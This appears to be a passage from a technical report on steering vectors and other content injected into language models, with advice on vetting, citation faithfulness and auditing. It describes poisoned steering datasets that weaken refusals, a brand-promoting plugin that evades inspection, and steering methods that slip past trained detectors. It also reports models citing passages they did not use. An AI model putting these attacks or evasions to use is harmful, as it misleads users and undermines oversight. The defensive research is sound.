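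The researchers who built the vector stores described earlier made the vectors themselves. If a shop filled a vector store with downloaded vectors instead, the system would choose and apply them automatically, without anyone checking them first. A bad vector filed under a common question would pass the gate and affect the answer to every customer who asked that question.

### Poisoned datasets

In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' study, the attacker publishes a dataset, a vector computed from it, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector matches the dataset. The attacker needs full access to a copy of the model, which anyone can get if the model is open, but does not need access to the victim's system.

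The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for four harmless effects: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. Each dataset had 20 pairs of texts. Changing 4% to 6% of the tokens was enough to weaken the models' refusals. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model and the effect. With vectors from the original datasets at the same strength, they complied with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases.

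The share of harmless replies that showed the advertised effect changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. Someone who tried the Spanish vector on ordinary questions would get answers in Spanish and have no reason to suspect anything.

In the eighth case, the lowercase vector on Gemma, the model already complied with 25% of harmful requests when the vector was unaltered. The vector also had its advertised effect in only 14% of harmless replies, so a user would probably have rejected it anyway.

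A certificate showing that a steering vector was correctly computed from its published texts doesn't protect users if someone altered those texts to make the vector harmful. A user can run the model on the texts, repeat the subtraction and get exactly the published vector, but the vector is still harmful. Signed caches have the same weakness.

Attackers can also target other shared steering components. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies backdoors hidden in the autoencoders that some methods use to find steering features. A team that computes its own vectors from a downloaded autoencoder still relies on a file supplied by someone else.

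### Hijacked plugins

Yan and colleagues studied a different goal, making a model recommend particular brands. Their malicious plugin is advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it does, but it also promotes a brand when users ask neutral shopping questions. The attacker is an ordinary developer with consumer hardware who uploads the plugin to a public site without knowing who will use it or what they will ask.

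The researchers tested six brands, including Coca-Cola and Mercedes, on five models. The table shows the percentage of replies to shopping questions that mentioned the brand, averaged over the six brands, and the percentage of unsafe requests that the model refused.

| Model | Brand mentions, no plugin | Brand mentions, with plugin | Refusals, no plugin | Refusals, with plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
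| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 81 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 94 | 84 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 81 | 16 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37 | 75 | 96 | 98 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36 | 77 | 92 | 96 |

Yan and colleagues report a top success rate of 97.8%, although their detailed results include one of 100%, for Nike on Llama-3.1-8B. They counted any reply that mentioned the brand as a success, and the models often mentioned it without the plugin (60% of the time for Nike on Qwen-2.5-7B). The increase over this baseline is therefore more informative than the top rate. With the plugin, at least 72% of the replies that mentioned the brand were positive about it.

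Yan and colleagues report that three kinds of inspection failed to detect the plugin: checks that the model's weights are intact, filters that look for suspicious meaning, and perplexity checks. They do not give separate results for each, so it is hard to judge how thorough the tests were. The failure of the weight checks is unsurprising, because the plugin does not change the weights. They also report that a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the activations cut the attack's success by 80%, but they do not break this figure down by model or brand.

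The plugin contains both a vector and the logic that determines when to apply it. A shop can avoid the risk from that logic by accepting only plain lists of numbers and applying them with its own code, which also prevents a file from running hidden code. When Yan and colleagues added a brand vector to a refusal vector without the rest of the plugin, replies still mentioned the brand 73% to 80% of the time, but the refusal rate was 56% to 68%, compared with 100% for the full plugin. A refusal test would have a good chance of detecting that drop. In a store with gates, however, a brand vector might act only on product questions, so a test made up of harmful requests would never trigger it.

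### Ordinary vectors can weaken refusals too

A vector can make a model less safe even if nobody has tampered with it. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two vectors made using only harmless data, one to reduce needless refusals and the other to make models answer in JSON, a machine-readable format. The first cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety, yet it raised Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

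Both vectors also increased the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One automated attack, which keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies, succeeded on Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for the cause. They made vectors for nine traits, using the averaging method from Llama 2, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points.

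The name of a trait is a poor guide to how its vector affects safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect of traits that involve going along with the user, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

The angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction is a better guide. Researchers compute this direction as a difference of means:

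r = mean(activations on harmful requests) − mean(activations on harmless requests)

Adding r makes the model more likely to refuse. Let r̂ be the same direction scaled to length one. The dot product h · r̂ then measures how far the state h points towards refusal, and steering with v changes it to

h · r̂ + α(v · r̂)

If v · r̂ is negative, adding v makes the model treat a harmful request more like a harmless one. The direction for "answer in JSON" need not be at right angles to r, so a vector built to produce JSON can easily have a component along r.

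For five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one of the two jailbreak templates. Each of those fits used only nine vectors. Qwen 3B, the smallest model, showed no relation under that template but a strong one under the other.

The overlap had a greater effect in larger models. Based on the fitted lines for that first template, adding a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction at strength 1 would raise the jailbreak's success rate by about 13 points on Qwen 7B, 18 on Qwen 14B and 19 on Qwen 32B. Part of this growth may come from longer vectors in the larger models, because a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength. The trend disappeared when the researchers sent harmful requests without a jailbreak. The average change across all vectors and strengths under the first template was 13 points on Qwen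 7B, 21 on Qwen 14B and 13 on Qwen 32B, so a larger model is not always affected more.

### How far removing the overlap helps

An obvious repair is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

On Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poisoned vectors, this removed on average 82% of the extra compliance with harmful requests and hardly affected the advertised behaviour. On the ordinary vectors in Li and colleagues' study, it reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 15% to 25% for the models larger than 3 billion parameters. For example, the average change on Qwen 14B under the first template fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

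The difference makes sense because the attacker had aimed at this particular direction, so subtracting it removed most of the damage, whereas an ordinary vector can affect refusals in other ways. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, and that later layers may partly restore the component that the repair removed.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Removing one refusal direction from the steering vector lowered attack success by 6.8%, and in most settings the steered model was then safer than the unsteered model. Removing more directions took away more of the vector's intended effect without a matching gain in safety. The repair is worth applying because it takes little effort and rarely weakens the intended effect, but a repaired vector still needs testing.

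### Reading the data and recomputing the vector

A team can check a supplied vector by inspecting the data, recomputing the vector, measuring its overlap with known safety directions, and then testing the steered model. The early steps take little effort, and a vector that fails one needs no further checks.

**Inspecting the data.** Someone should read the pairs and confirm that they differ in the stated trait and in little else. This catches mislabelled data, careless pairs and openly harmful text, but it will probably miss the kind of poisoning described above, because the altered texts read like ordinary paraphrases. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag harmful or tampered texts. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set and none of the 448 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones. Eleven of those 17 came from a single original sentence, in which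 a word swap happened to produce something alarming. Comparing the dataset with an older copy from elsewhere would reveal the changes more reliably, but a newly published dataset has no older copy.

The shop then recomputes the vector by running its own copy of the model on the texts, and compares the result with the supplied file. A large difference suggests a damaged file, a different model version or a vector that someone has swapped. Small differences can come from rounding. This check doesn't detect poisoned data, and many shared files come without the data needed to run it.

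For a simple trait, the shop can avoid using the stranger's dataset. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' honest vectors needed only 20 pairs each, which one person could write in an afternoon, and llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* turns such pairs into a control vector. The shop's own vector still has to go through the remaining steps, because Xiong and colleagues also made their vectors themselves.

### Measuring overlap with safety directions

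For this step, the shop computes the refusal direction from its own harmful and harmless prompts, at the layer where it will add the vector. It then calculates the cosine between the two:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0, 2) and a supplied vector is v = (4, −3). Their dot product is 4 × 0 + (−3) × 2 = −6, and their lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is −6/10 = −0.6. The vector points strongly away from refusal. Subtracting the overlap leaves (4, 0), which has a cosine of zero. For a vector of (4, −0.2), the cosine would be only about −0.05.

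Measured values help in judging whether a cosine is large. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that cosines between random directions in Qwen3-14B and a steering vector varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.014, so a cosine of −0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But honest vectors are not random, and in the poisoning study their cosines with the refusal direction reached 0.10 in absolute value. The poisoned vectors had average cosines of −0.22 to −0.59.

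A cut-off of 0.10 would have separated the two groups. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the cut-off and stays below it, but only with the lower-case vector on Llama. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 55% to 5.7%, close to the 4.3% for the honest vector. The cut-off may be too loose for larger models, since, according to Li and colleagues' fitted lines, a cosine of −0.1 could still raise jailbreak success by almost 20 points.

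The cosine also ignores strength. At α = 2, the vector (4, −3) moves the state 6 units away from refusal and (4, −0.2) moves it 0.4 units. At α = 30, the second vector would move it 6 units as well, although its cosine would still be −0.05. If the store applies several vectors at once, their effects add up:

total push along r̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ(vᵢ · r̂)

Three vectors could each pass the check but steer the model too strongly when added together. The system could calculate their sum for each question and refuse to apply them if it exceeded a limit, although none of these studies tested such a rule.

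A single direction cannot represent everything the shop needs to check for. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions failed to capture refusal in general contexts on two models. A vector that promotes a brand might not overlap with refusal at all. The shop could compute more directions, for example from texts that praise a product and texts that describe it neutrally, but it can only check for problems it has thought of.

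### Testing at the strength to be used

The last step is to run the steered model and compare it with the same model without steering, using the layers, strength and software of the live service. This would also catch the wrong default strength in jukofyork's files or a vector that the software silently ignored. How the system adds the vector matters too. In their main tests, Aidakhmetov and colleagues added it only while the model read the prompt. When they added two of the poisoned vectors at every generated token as well, compliance with harmful requests still reached 43% and 40%, at lower strengths than before.

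The test needs several kinds of prompt:

- **Harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.** Plain requests alone would have missed much of the damage that Li and colleagues found.
- **Harmless requests that sound dangerous.** Some vectors make a model refuse too much. An assistant might then decline to help a customer choose a kitchen knife.
- **Questions about products.** The shop can count how often each brand appears with and without the vector. The refusal test would make a plugin like Yan and colleagues' look like an improvement.
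- **Unrelated tasks.** These show whether the vector has damaged the model's general abilities.
- **The advertised behaviour.** A vector can work backwards by honest mistake, as when a badly chosen reference made a dislike of jazz produce jazz recommendations.

Good results on unrelated tasks are weak evidence that a steering vector is safe. In Li and colleagues' tests, steering changed Qwen 32B's score on a broad knowledge test by at most 1.5 points, even though the same kind of steering strongly affected jailbreaks. Some other models were less stable, with Llama 7B's score falling by up to 8.5 points and Qwen 7B's rising by up to 12.3.

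Any test can miss behaviour that its prompts don't trigger, and a small test can also miss rare failures. If the model refuses all of n independent harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 3% for a test of 100. If the store has gates, the shop has to test each vector with its gate forced open as well as in normal use, because otherwise the vector may never take effect during the test.

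Monitoring the live system could catch some injected vectors that people miss when reading the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector for models that process images and text. It compares the states of neighbouring layers and raises an alarm when they differ in an unusual way. Approved vectors also cause such differences, so an organisation that steers on purpose would have to calibrate the detector to its own vectors.

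Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. Developers also need to repeat them for each new version of the model, because both the vector and the refusal direction are specific to the model that produced them. Retesting a store of a thousand vectors is a lot of work, so developers may prefer to keep a few well-tested ones before testing the whole system.

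## Telling users where an answer came from

A customer who reads "You have 30 days to return it" may want to know where the 30-day limit came from. Many assistants add a link or a bracketed number after the sentence. That citation could mean that the page supports the sentence, or that the model wrote the sentence because of the page. Researchers have measured how often the two differ in text retrieval, where the cited passage is visible in the prompt. Internal injection makes the cause harder to establish because the prompt no longer contains everything that shaped the answer.

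### Support and cause

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. A citation that meets only the first two is correct but unfaithful. This can happen through what they call post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from its parametric knowledge and then looks for a passage that agrees.

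In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model cites the first, nobody can tell from the output whether the answer came from that document or from the model's training. Some systems write the whole answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards, so their citations are unfaithful by design, even when they are correct.

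A customer may not care whether the assistant used the page it cites. If the linked page gives 30 days, it confirms the answer either way. The distinction matters more to the shop, especially when its policy changes. Suppose a newer model learned the 30-day rule in training and cites the policy page without relying on it. The citation looks sound until the shop extends the period to 45 days and updates the page, but the assistant keeps answering "30 days". An engineer investigating the mistake would also waste time on the cited page, since the answer didn't come from there.

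### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for text retrieval. They took a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before, and 55% when it was a passage the model had already cited for something else.

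These figures don't show how often the model would have cited the same passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control that left out the planted words. For some tests, they chose passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. All the control answers therefore cited the passage somewhere, compared with 79% to 90% of answers after planting.

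The control is simpler for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, so without planting, the model moves its citation to the altered passage for 0% of claims. With planting, it did so for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all use Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages.

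In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

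On a more charitable reading of these results, a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the one with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happens. The test also changes which passage the model cites without changing its answer, so it shows that citations can follow matching words, but not that the answer came from training.

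### Replacing a fact with a false one

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer more directly, with a method they call counterfactual value substitution:

1. **Answer.** The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. **Substitute.** The researchers find a number, often a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
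3. **Ask again.** If the model now gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it answered from memory. The researchers discard cases where it gives neither.

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that false date, and its citations were faithful. When the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model gave the true date, 1977, but cited three of the passages.

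The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers. The first column of results shows the share of classifiable claims that came from memory.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
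| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Larger Qwen models generally answered from memory more often, but model family mattered too, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory and 93% to 98% of those from the passages, so checking whether a claim had a citation was almost no help in telling where it came from.

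The measured rate depends on how far the new number is from the true one. Moving dates by only two to five years lowered the rate to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, while moving them by 120 to 200 years raised it to 16.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that puts the iPhone in the 1800s, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate. The rate also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four.

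An early version of the test exaggerated the problem because it left the passages' titles unchanged. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had 2029 in its text, the model could still read the true year in the title. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Three people also judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority view matched the label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer was labelled as coming from the passages, but the people judged that it came from memory. In most of these, the model repeated the false number but objected to it. For example, when told that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, it gave that year but warned that the source might contain an error. About a quarter of the model's answers were similar, and excluding them would raise its rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

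The test covers only claims with a suitable number, and it identifies the source by creating a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. In ordinary use, the two often agree. A model that follows a passage contradicting its memory might still answer from memory when they agree, so the rate of answering from memory could be higher in ordinary use than in these figures.

### How one model decides to cite

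Citations would be easier to trust if the model's decision to cite depended on how it found the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this dependence in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations between the two runs and measured whether the model was more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

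Early layers detected that the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Middle layers passed this signal on, and late layers turned it into a citation. The model's state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite in parallel with answering, not as a result of it. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than this suggests. They also tested only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

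The researchers could change how often the model cited without retraining it. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening another set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. An operator could use the same technique to make an assistant cite more often without making it rely more on its sources, so a high citation rate is poor evidence of faithfulness.

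### Looking for unfaithful citations

The usual automatic check uses another model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. When Abbas and colleagues used such a checker to detect claims that a model had made from memory, its average AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. They argue that this failure is unavoidable because a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer.

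That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from the test passages. The passages Qwen2.5-7B cited contained the claimed number for none of its claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of its other cited claims. A careful checker should have noticed, but this one gave the claims from memory slightly higher support scores than the others. It therefore missed contradictions in the test, and in ordinary use there would often be none to find.

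Another approach is to ask the model which evidence it used. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested this on models that handle text, audio and video by hiding the evidence a model cited and measuring the effect. With documents, hiding the same amount of evidence chosen by OmniTrace's own method had 1.7 times the effect of hiding what Qwen2.5-Omni cited. With audio it had 3.1 times the effect, and with video there was no difference. Asking for citations also changed some of the answers.

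One way to trace a claim to its source is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the claim becomes. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, this method did only a little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of about 0.61. Removing the passage that supplied a number in the claim makes little difference if the model can get the same number from another passage or from memory.

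The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. A simple version for a number v is:

change = log p(v | question, passages) − log p(v | question)

Suppose the passages raise the probability of "30" from 0.01 to 0.90. Its natural log rises by 4.5, so the answer probably depended on the passages. If the probability was already 0.60 without them, the log rises by only 0.4, and the answer may have come from the model's memory. The two best versions of this comparison had an average AUROC of 0.79.

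In practice, a detector isn't told which number to examine. When it had to check every number in an answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The comparison also measures what the model can produce without the passages, which may differ from what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could have produced 220 of the original numbers on its own, but in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passage. Among those 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.65.

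### Why most flags would be wrong

An assistant could use such a detector to warn customers that an answer may not have come from the cited page. Whether the warnings are useful depends on how common the problem is. Let p be the share of claims that come from memory, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right, or precision, is:

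precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

At the 8.2% rate measured for Qwen2.5-7B, 82 of every 1,000 cited claims would come from memory. An illustrative detector might catch 70% of these and wrongly flag 25% of the rest, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.8. It would flag 57 of the claims from memory and 230 of the 918 sound citations, so only 57 of its 287 flags, or about one in five, would be right.

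Without warnings, the assistant presents the source truthfully for 918 of the 1,000 claims. With them, it does so for only 745, because the 230 false alarms outnumber the 57 correct warnings. For half of its warnings to be correct at this prevalence, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 6% of sound citations.

Abbas and colleagues found the same problem with their real detector, whose precision never exceeded 0.45 on any model. If missing a claim from memory is c times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when precision exceeds 1/(1 + c). A precision of one in five would be acceptable only if a miss were more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true of medical advice, where a false alarm only makes someone check a sound source. For a returns policy, the shop would do better to show customers the page and let them read it.

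### Three possible causes of a claim

In text retrieval, a claim can come from the prompt or from the model's training. With internal injection, it can also come from the injected item, which a user can't see even by reading the whole conversation. This is true of the banks in *Memory Inception*, for example.

A model may present injected content as its own, as Jumle found with stored traits. Suppose a customer told the assistant that she was on a tight budget. If the assistant later said "I always look for the cheapest kettle", she would have little reason to connect the recommendation with her earlier remark.

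For each cause, a citation can be missing, point to the wrong page, or be invented. The table gives examples for the answer "30 days".

| Cause | Missing | Wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The returns page in the prompt | The answer has no link | The link goes to the delivery page, which was also in the prompt | The link goes to a page that does not exist |
| A cache or adapter made from the returns page | The answer has no link, so it looks as if it came from training | The link goes to a page in the prompt that also mentions returns | The model makes up an address for the policy page |
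| Training | Nothing tells the customer that the model answered from memory | The link goes to the policy page, which agrees but played no part | The model names a page that the system never retrieved |

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from its own memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. Leaving it out works in text retrieval, where a missing citation can mean the answer came from training. With internal injection, the answer could also have come from an uncited injected item, so the assistant would need to state when it answered from training.

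No published study appears to have measured how often these errors occur with injected content. Van Dort and Heuss's finding on name matching suggests that the risk differs between routes. With a full cache, the model might detect the match because the cache still has keys and values for the name in the document, whereas an adapter has no document tokens to match. If another page in the prompt mentions returns, the model might cite that page for a fact that came from the adapter.

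Detectors that use a model's internal activity could also mistake one cause of an answer for another. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model takes from its input through attention from what it recalls through its MLP layers. It uses both to predict whether a cited document supports a claim, not whether the document caused the model to make that claim. Correct citations tended to come with stronger MLP activity, so heavy use of stored knowledge was not a sign of a bad citation. The adapters that Su and colleagues trained change only the MLP weights, so a detector of this kind would probably classify an adapter's content as recall from training, even though the system had attached the adapter moments earlier.

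Several causes can also contribute to one answer. In Tang and colleagues' tests, models usually did best with both a document's text and its adapter. If both contain the 30-day limit, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though both contributed. A single link labelled "source" can't show both contributions.

The shop could extend value substitution to distinguish between the possible sources of an answer. It could leave "14 days" in the model's training, put "30 days" in the prompt, and build a test cache or adapter from a copy of the page that gives 45 days. An answer of "45 days" would suggest that the injected item was the source. The test would need the same care as the one with the Olympic titles, because an old number could remain in the rewritten copies and practice questions used to train an adapter. It would show only which source the model follows when the sources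 disagree.

### Attaching sources from the retrieval log

A system has a record of the items it loaded, so the interface can add source links without relying on the model for citations. Whenever the gate lets the returns item through, the customer would see a link to the returns page. This prevents invented links and would work for any route, provided the system stores each item's source page with it.

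A retrieval log shows which items were available to the model, but the model may not have used them. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) makes the same distinction for search engines, where listing a source does not establish that its content went into the answer. Two experiments described earlier suggest that the gap between what is available and what is used could be large for injected content.

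In Tang and colleagues' test on recent news, a source list taken from the log would have cited the right article for every answer the model gave with an adapter, including the four in five that were wrong. Most of the correct answers may not have come from the adapter, since the model did almost as well without it.

With Jumle's stored memories, an assistant might say that it doesn't know the name of the user's dog, above a note crediting the memory that contains the name. It might also recommend jazz and cite the user's statement that she can't stand jazz, because a badly written memory of a dislike makes the assistant favor the thing the user dislikes.

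The interface should therefore label the item "Loaded for this answer", which the log can establish, rather than "Source", which implies that the item caused the answer. It should also show the relevant sentence from the version of the page that the system converted. If the answer is "14 days" and the sentence gives 30, the customer can see that something is wrong without understanding adapters.

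Asking the question again with the gate closed can reveal a knowledge conflict, and it also gives better evidence of whether the injected item caused the answer. If the answer changes from "30 days" to "14 days", the item made the difference, as long as the model's answers don't vary by chance. If the answer stays the same, the item may still have contributed, because the model could have known the answer already. The shop might run this check only on disputed answers to limit the extra computation.

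Some injected items have no page to link to. For example, a steering vector for a friendly tone may come from hundreds of pairs of prompts, none of which is a source in the usual sense. Telling users in general terms that the assistant's tone is steered would be more honest than giving them a link.

ChatGPT can already list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to a personalised reply, according to OpenAI's undated help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The page warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". People who open a shared link to the conversation see the reply without the list. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* points out that an incomplete list could conflict with a company's own audit records. A shop could have the same problem if it shows customers one list of sources and keeps another.

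### What users make of sources

Source lists affect how much people trust an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in the answers they gave with an AI system's help. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the system, but some still relied on it too much. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites earlier work in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported them.

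How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro included links in 84.7% of its replies, the lowest share of the models tested, but came third in accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 included links in 97.8% of its replies and came fifth in accuracy at 85.0%.

No published study appears to have tested how people understand sources for internally injected content. The nearest one, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), is about tone. In it, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of steered text. Moderate steering made most of the intended emotions stronger while keeping the text easy to understand. Participants rated the strength of the emotion and the clarity of the text, but were not asked what had produced either.

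People would probably trust an answer produced with injected content more if it came with a list of sources, as they do with text retrieval. That trust could do harm when a listed source had no effect on the answer. A shop could test this by showing customers a mixture of right and wrong answers, with the sources labelled either "Source" or "Loaded for this answer", and comparing how often customers open the page and notice the mistakes under each label.

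## Leaving a record that auditors can check

A label such as "Loaded for this answer" is only as reliable as the shop's own records, and someone outside the shop may need to check them. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her 14 days when the policy allows 30, and a consumer regulator sends an auditor. How much the auditor can find out depends on whether the shop allows only conversations with the assistant, provides a copy of the model whose activations the auditor can read, or hands over its logs as well.

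### What outputs can establish

The auditor needs no special access to put the same questions to the shop's assistant and to a public copy of the model it supposedly runs on. If the answers differ consistently, the two systems are not the same. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that such a test can't identify the cause. It could be an injected vector, another version of the model, further training, a hidden system prompt, the retrieved passages or the sampling settings.

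The measurements may also be unstable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports two pre-registered rounds of measurements that used language models on shared online services. The researchers logged and hashed every request and response and found no fault in the software, yet both rounds missed a reliability threshold set in advance. So an auditor who gets different answers on different days can't assume that the shop changed something in between.

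### Asking the model about steering

The auditor could also ask the assistant whether anyone has altered its internal states. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to answer this question. They added the vector for a concept, such as "London", to the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the network, and trained each model to report the injection and name the concept. Other training examples had random noise, no injection, or a prompt that hinted at the wrong concept.

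On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven models reported an injection when nothing had been injected. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, to see whether a model that can detect steering can also resist it. All figures in the table are percentages.

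| Model | Injections detected, before and after training | Concepts named, after training | Steered into the wrong answer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 → 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2 → 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 → 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1 → 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 → 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2 → 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 → 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 → 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 → 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0 → 42.6 |

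All five models became easier to steer after training, partly because they stayed fluent under strong steering and gave the wrong answer that the vector promoted. The same steering often made the original models incoherent.

Detection depends on the vector's strength and on how much activations normally vary in its direction. Under a simplified statistical model, Fonseca Rivera and Africa write the signal-to-noise ratio as:

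SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes the normal variation. Suppose v has length 4 and lies along a direction that varies independently of the others. If the standard deviation in that direction is 8, the ratio at α = 1 is 0.5. If it is 1, the ratio is 4. On Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 94% at α = 2, so weak steering could easily go unreported.

The trained models also missed vectors unlike those in their training data. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the usual difference-of-means vector was about 0.7 or more. It detected only 1% to 9% of vectors from three methods that produced similarities below 0.3. An operator who wanted to hide steering could choose one of those three methods.

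Training models to detect steering had other harmful effects. Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests, without any steering, rose from 1% to 23%. A shop would not want to serve customers with such a model. It could keep a separate one for audits, but the audits would then run the stored vectors on weights they were not made for.

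### What untrained models can report

Some models detect steering without this special training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, explained the experiment in the prompt and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected about 39% of the injections and gave no false alarms. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, the same model answered "Yes" about 40% of the time, with or without an injection.

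The researchers traced the answers to two groups of features in the MLP layers. Features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an injected vector and suppress the "No" features, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the most important "No" features to their unsteered levels, detection fell to about 10%.

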